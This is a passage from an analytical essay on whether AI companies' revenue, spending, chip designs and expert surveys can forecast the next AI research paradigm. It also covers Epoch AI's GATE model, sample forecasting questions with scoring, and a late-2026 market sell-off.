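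Companies' spending would have been a more useful guide to the next direction than their revenue. In 2013 Google bought Hinton's company and started work on the TPU while its advertising still depended on logistic regression. OpenAI closed Sora to concentrate on coding and business customers while consumers still provided most of its revenue. But spending can also mislead. In the 1980s Japan's Fifth Generation Project and DARPA both put large sums into symbolic AI shortly before it declined.

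### Models that link money to ability

Some forecasters build mathematical models of the whole loop from investment to better AI and back. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is one of the most detailed. In this model, investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and algorithms. The result is a stock of "effective compute", which is the number of calculations multiplied by how much useful work each one does. If H is the computation that a dollar buys and S is the efficiency of the software, a unit of effective compute costs:

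1/(H × S)

An NVIDIA H100 chip is priced at about $30,000 and can do roughly 3 × 10²² operations a year, so H is about 10¹⁸ operations a year per dollar. If new algorithms halve the computation needed for the same result, S doubles and the cost falls by half. In the studies Epoch AI cites, halving the computation has taken between 9 and 16 months.

As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the economy's tasks, starting with the easiest. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

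The tasks in GATE differ only in how much effective compute they require. Suppose AI needs 10²⁷ operations to learn programming and 10²⁹ to learn to negotiate contracts. Extra investment makes both happen sooner, but programming always comes first, even if companies would pay ten times as much for a negotiator. Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote that incentives in the model can change the timing of automation but not its order. GATE therefore assumes that money funds AI without influencing what kind people build, so it can't test whether money has that influence.

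It also has no competing laboratories or product prices. A single imaginary planner makes every investment for the long-term benefit of consumers, and would have no reason to drop a video app because a rival was earning more from coding. Epoch AI also notes that a new design might make previously impossible tasks possible without making existing ones much cheaper, and that a single measure of effective compute cannot represent both kinds of progress.

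A cruder method fits revenue directly to a score for AI ability. If revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on an index, and the index is rising by 10 points a year, then revenue is forecast to grow by a factor of 10^(10/15), or about 4.6, each year. The forecast assumes that future products will turn ability into sales as well as past ones did, and it leaves out any promising approach that has no customers.

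*GATE* is most useful for estimating how soon AI will reach some level if the paradigm stays the same. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) recommends using many such models to forecast what more computing power will bring, but calls predicting true paradigm shifts "near impossible". It describes the current paradigm as large transformers that are trained on human-made data, then trained further, and then keep fixed weights, and it treats many active research topics as extensions of that paradigm. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), from the computing researchers' association CRA, similarly notes that people often recognise a new paradigm only after the old one's limitations have become clear.

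### Whether revenue growth will bend

You and Bye offer two explanations for the rapid growth in 2026. The first is that coding agents became good enough to sell, causing a burst of growth that will soon fade, much as OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT, and then only threefold in 2024. The second is that each improvement lets AI do another kind of work, so growth continues as AI spreads through the economy.

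AI revenue cannot keep growing at the same rate for long. You and Bye put the AI market at about a thousandth of the world economy. If it tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about 6.3 years (log(1,000)/log(3)). They do not consider this a reasonable forecast. Either growth slows within about six years, or AI transforms the economy.

The evidence has since shifted towards a slowdown. The two companies' combined run rate rose 14 per cent, from $105 billion in August to about $120 billion in September. Tripling every year would have meant growth of about 20 per cent over two months. OpenAI's share of the total then stayed flat through November. A few months of data are not enough to settle the question, especially because Anthropic's models were weaker than their rivals for part of that time. Growth also slowed in 2024, then sped up again in 2025.

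The reason for further growth will matter as much as the rate. You and Bye distinguish between progress, in which better models win more work, and diffusion, in which more people start using existing models. They suggest that if models stopped improving after revenue passed $300 billion a year, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. Revenue could therefore keep rising for years after a paradigm had stalled. Something like this happened with symbolic AI, when sales of Lisp machines more than doubled between 1985 and 1986, just before the market collapsed.

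### What experts expect from current methods

Expert opinion is an obvious alternative to revenue for forecasting which AI paradigm will come next. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts which approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The 170 respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked.

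| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine several mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Methods learned from studying how the brain computes | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large collections of data | 35.5% |
| A method nobody yet knew of | 32.5% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| Bayesian nets, a type of graphical model | 2.6% |

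Most respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey did not choose neural networks, even though they answered in the months after a deep network won ImageNet. This was a poor forecast of the next ten years of research, although the respondents were right to rate logic and Bayesian nets lower. The survey asked about a more distant goal, so it is too early for a final judgment of their answers. The sample also included philosophers and people who had attended conferences on AGI, and only 31 per cent of those invited replied.

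In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of 475 researchers said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, TechSpot reports. About two-thirds of the respondents worked at universities, according to The Decoder. The heads of the leading laboratories were far more optimistic. Fortune (2025) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying AGI could come as early as 2026, and points out that such predictions help to justify huge spending on computing.

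The academics had less reason to promote current methods, but also less experience with the largest models. Researchers have recently been much too cautious about what those models can do. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, who gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026.

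Even if the 76 per cent are right, their answer doesn't identify which approach would come next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes whether scaling will be enough as arguably the central disagreement in the field. Among the doubters, some expect improved neural networks or a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning, while others think current systems lack something basic, such as an understanding of cause and effect. The strongest doubters think current systems may also be unable to invent the designs that would replace them. If current systems can invent those designs, revenue from today's agents could pay for the discovery of a different paradigm, which a forecast based on extending current sales would miss.

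### Choosing what to watch

A forecaster can do better by combining several kinds of evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a panel survey on AI companies' valuations, hiring and data-centre construction. Four indicators seem most useful for the narrower question of where revenue is pushing AI.

| Indicator | What a change could show | Main weakness |
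|---|---|---|
| Revenue by product | Which products can pay for more research | Products overlap, and companies count sales differently |
| Pricing model | Whether short answers, long runs or finished jobs earn most | Customers can change plans without changing their work |
| Allocation of computing power | What laboratories expect to sell or need next | Companies seldom publish it |
| Chip designs | Which calculations engineers expect to matter in two or three years | Designs favour today's largest customers |

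Revenue and prices mostly reflect decisions customers have already made. Computing power and chip designs are better indicators of the future, because a company has to commit money to them before it knows what will sell.

An indicator becomes a forecast only when someone adds a date and a way to judge the result. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, grades its own predictions each year. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that of its ten predictions from 2025, two were right, five partly right and three wrong. The newest set ends with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. Lee contrasts this with an expert panel that defined AGI as AI that beats the top 10 per cent of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person would cost. The panel's median date was 2050, but people who disagree about the date may simply be using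 different definitions.

Some of the other predictions are more useful. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents. Such a rule would suggest that people were letting agents spend money without approving each payment. It also predicts that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without a new model. That would be a step away from models whose learning ends before anyone buys them.

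The result of a forecast can also depend on which source is used to settle it. On 29 September 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's run rate at nearly $70 billion. A forecast that it would pass $60 billion by the end of the month would have looked correct that day, but wrong once the figure was corrected to $50 billion. A good question therefore names the document to use and says how to treat later corrections.

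These three questions would each test a different part of the argument about revenue:

- **Pricing:** Will usage charges make up more than 70 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2027? Its annual report for that year decides, fees for completed tasks count as usage, and the question is void if the company no longer publishes the split.
- **Agents or assistance:** Will automation make up at least 80 per cent of business use in the last Anthropic Economic Index published before 1 January 2028? The definition is the one in the September 2025 edition, which put the figure at 77 per cent. The question is void if no later edition uses that definition.
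- **A different approach:** Will AMI, World Labs or Odyssey ML reach a run rate of $500 million by 31 December 2028? A company statement, or a report by Reuters or Bloomberg, decides if it appears by 31 March 2029, including any correction made by then.

On the pricing question, the share of revenue from usage fell from 82.8 per cent in 2025 to 80.2 per cent in the first half of 2026. The midpoints of those periods are nine months apart. If the share keeps falling at the same rate for another 15 months, it will be about 76 per cent in the middle of 2027. A trend based on two observations is very uncertain, so a standard deviation of 6 percentage points seems reasonable. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the share stays above 70 per cent is about 84 per cent. Some customers have complained about unpredictable bills and may prefer fixed prices, which lowers the estimate to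 perhaps 80 per cent.

One common way to score the forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no, while someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

Scores like these could also show whether revenue helps predict the direction of AI. Researchers could give two groups of forecasters the same information about AI abilities, computing power and chip designs, but give the revenue figures to only one group. If that group scored no better over a few dozen questions about new products and methods, the revenue figures would be adding little to the forecasts.

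### If investors stop paying

All of these forecasts would change if laboratories could no longer raise money, which began to look like a realistic possibility in autumn 2026. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 per cent to 24,315, about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* describes worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and possible political limits on new data centres. By 4 December the Nasdaq had slipped to 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*.

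This is a steep fall but not yet a funding collapse. Anthropic still priced a share offering worth tens of billions of dollars. In a collapse, investors would refuse to finance new data centres on any terms the laboratories could accept.

Laboratories would then have to fund their work from what customers paid. Anthropic has made commitments it cannot cancel to spend $441 billion on computing. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years and revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $17 billion, they would take about 65 per cent of revenue. The company would have strong reasons to protect coding agents and cut research with no prospect of early sales. For a year or two, current revenue would probably be a better guide to what laboratories build than it is now.

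Revenue might be a worse guide over a longer period. If the AI industry collapsed, researchers who lost their jobs could take their skills to other approaches, and cheap second-hand GPUs would help any that still used neural networks. The last great disappointment in AI, after the expert systems of the 1980s, did not determine what came next. Neural-network research survived it partly because public funders in Canada kept paying. Such a collapse now would hurt start-ups that depend on investors, but those that had recently raised money might outlast it.

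A forecaster can include this scenario by estimating each probability with and without a collapse. Businesses can cut usage charges immediately, whereas many subscriptions run until the end of a contract, so a collapse that also frightened customers would probably reduce the share of Anthropic's revenue from usage. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a collapse before the end of 2027, and that the chance of usage staying above 70 per cent is then 60 per cent instead of 80. The overall probability is:

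0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76

The 20 per cent is a judgement, and a forecaster should raise it if a leading laboratory fails to complete a funding round.
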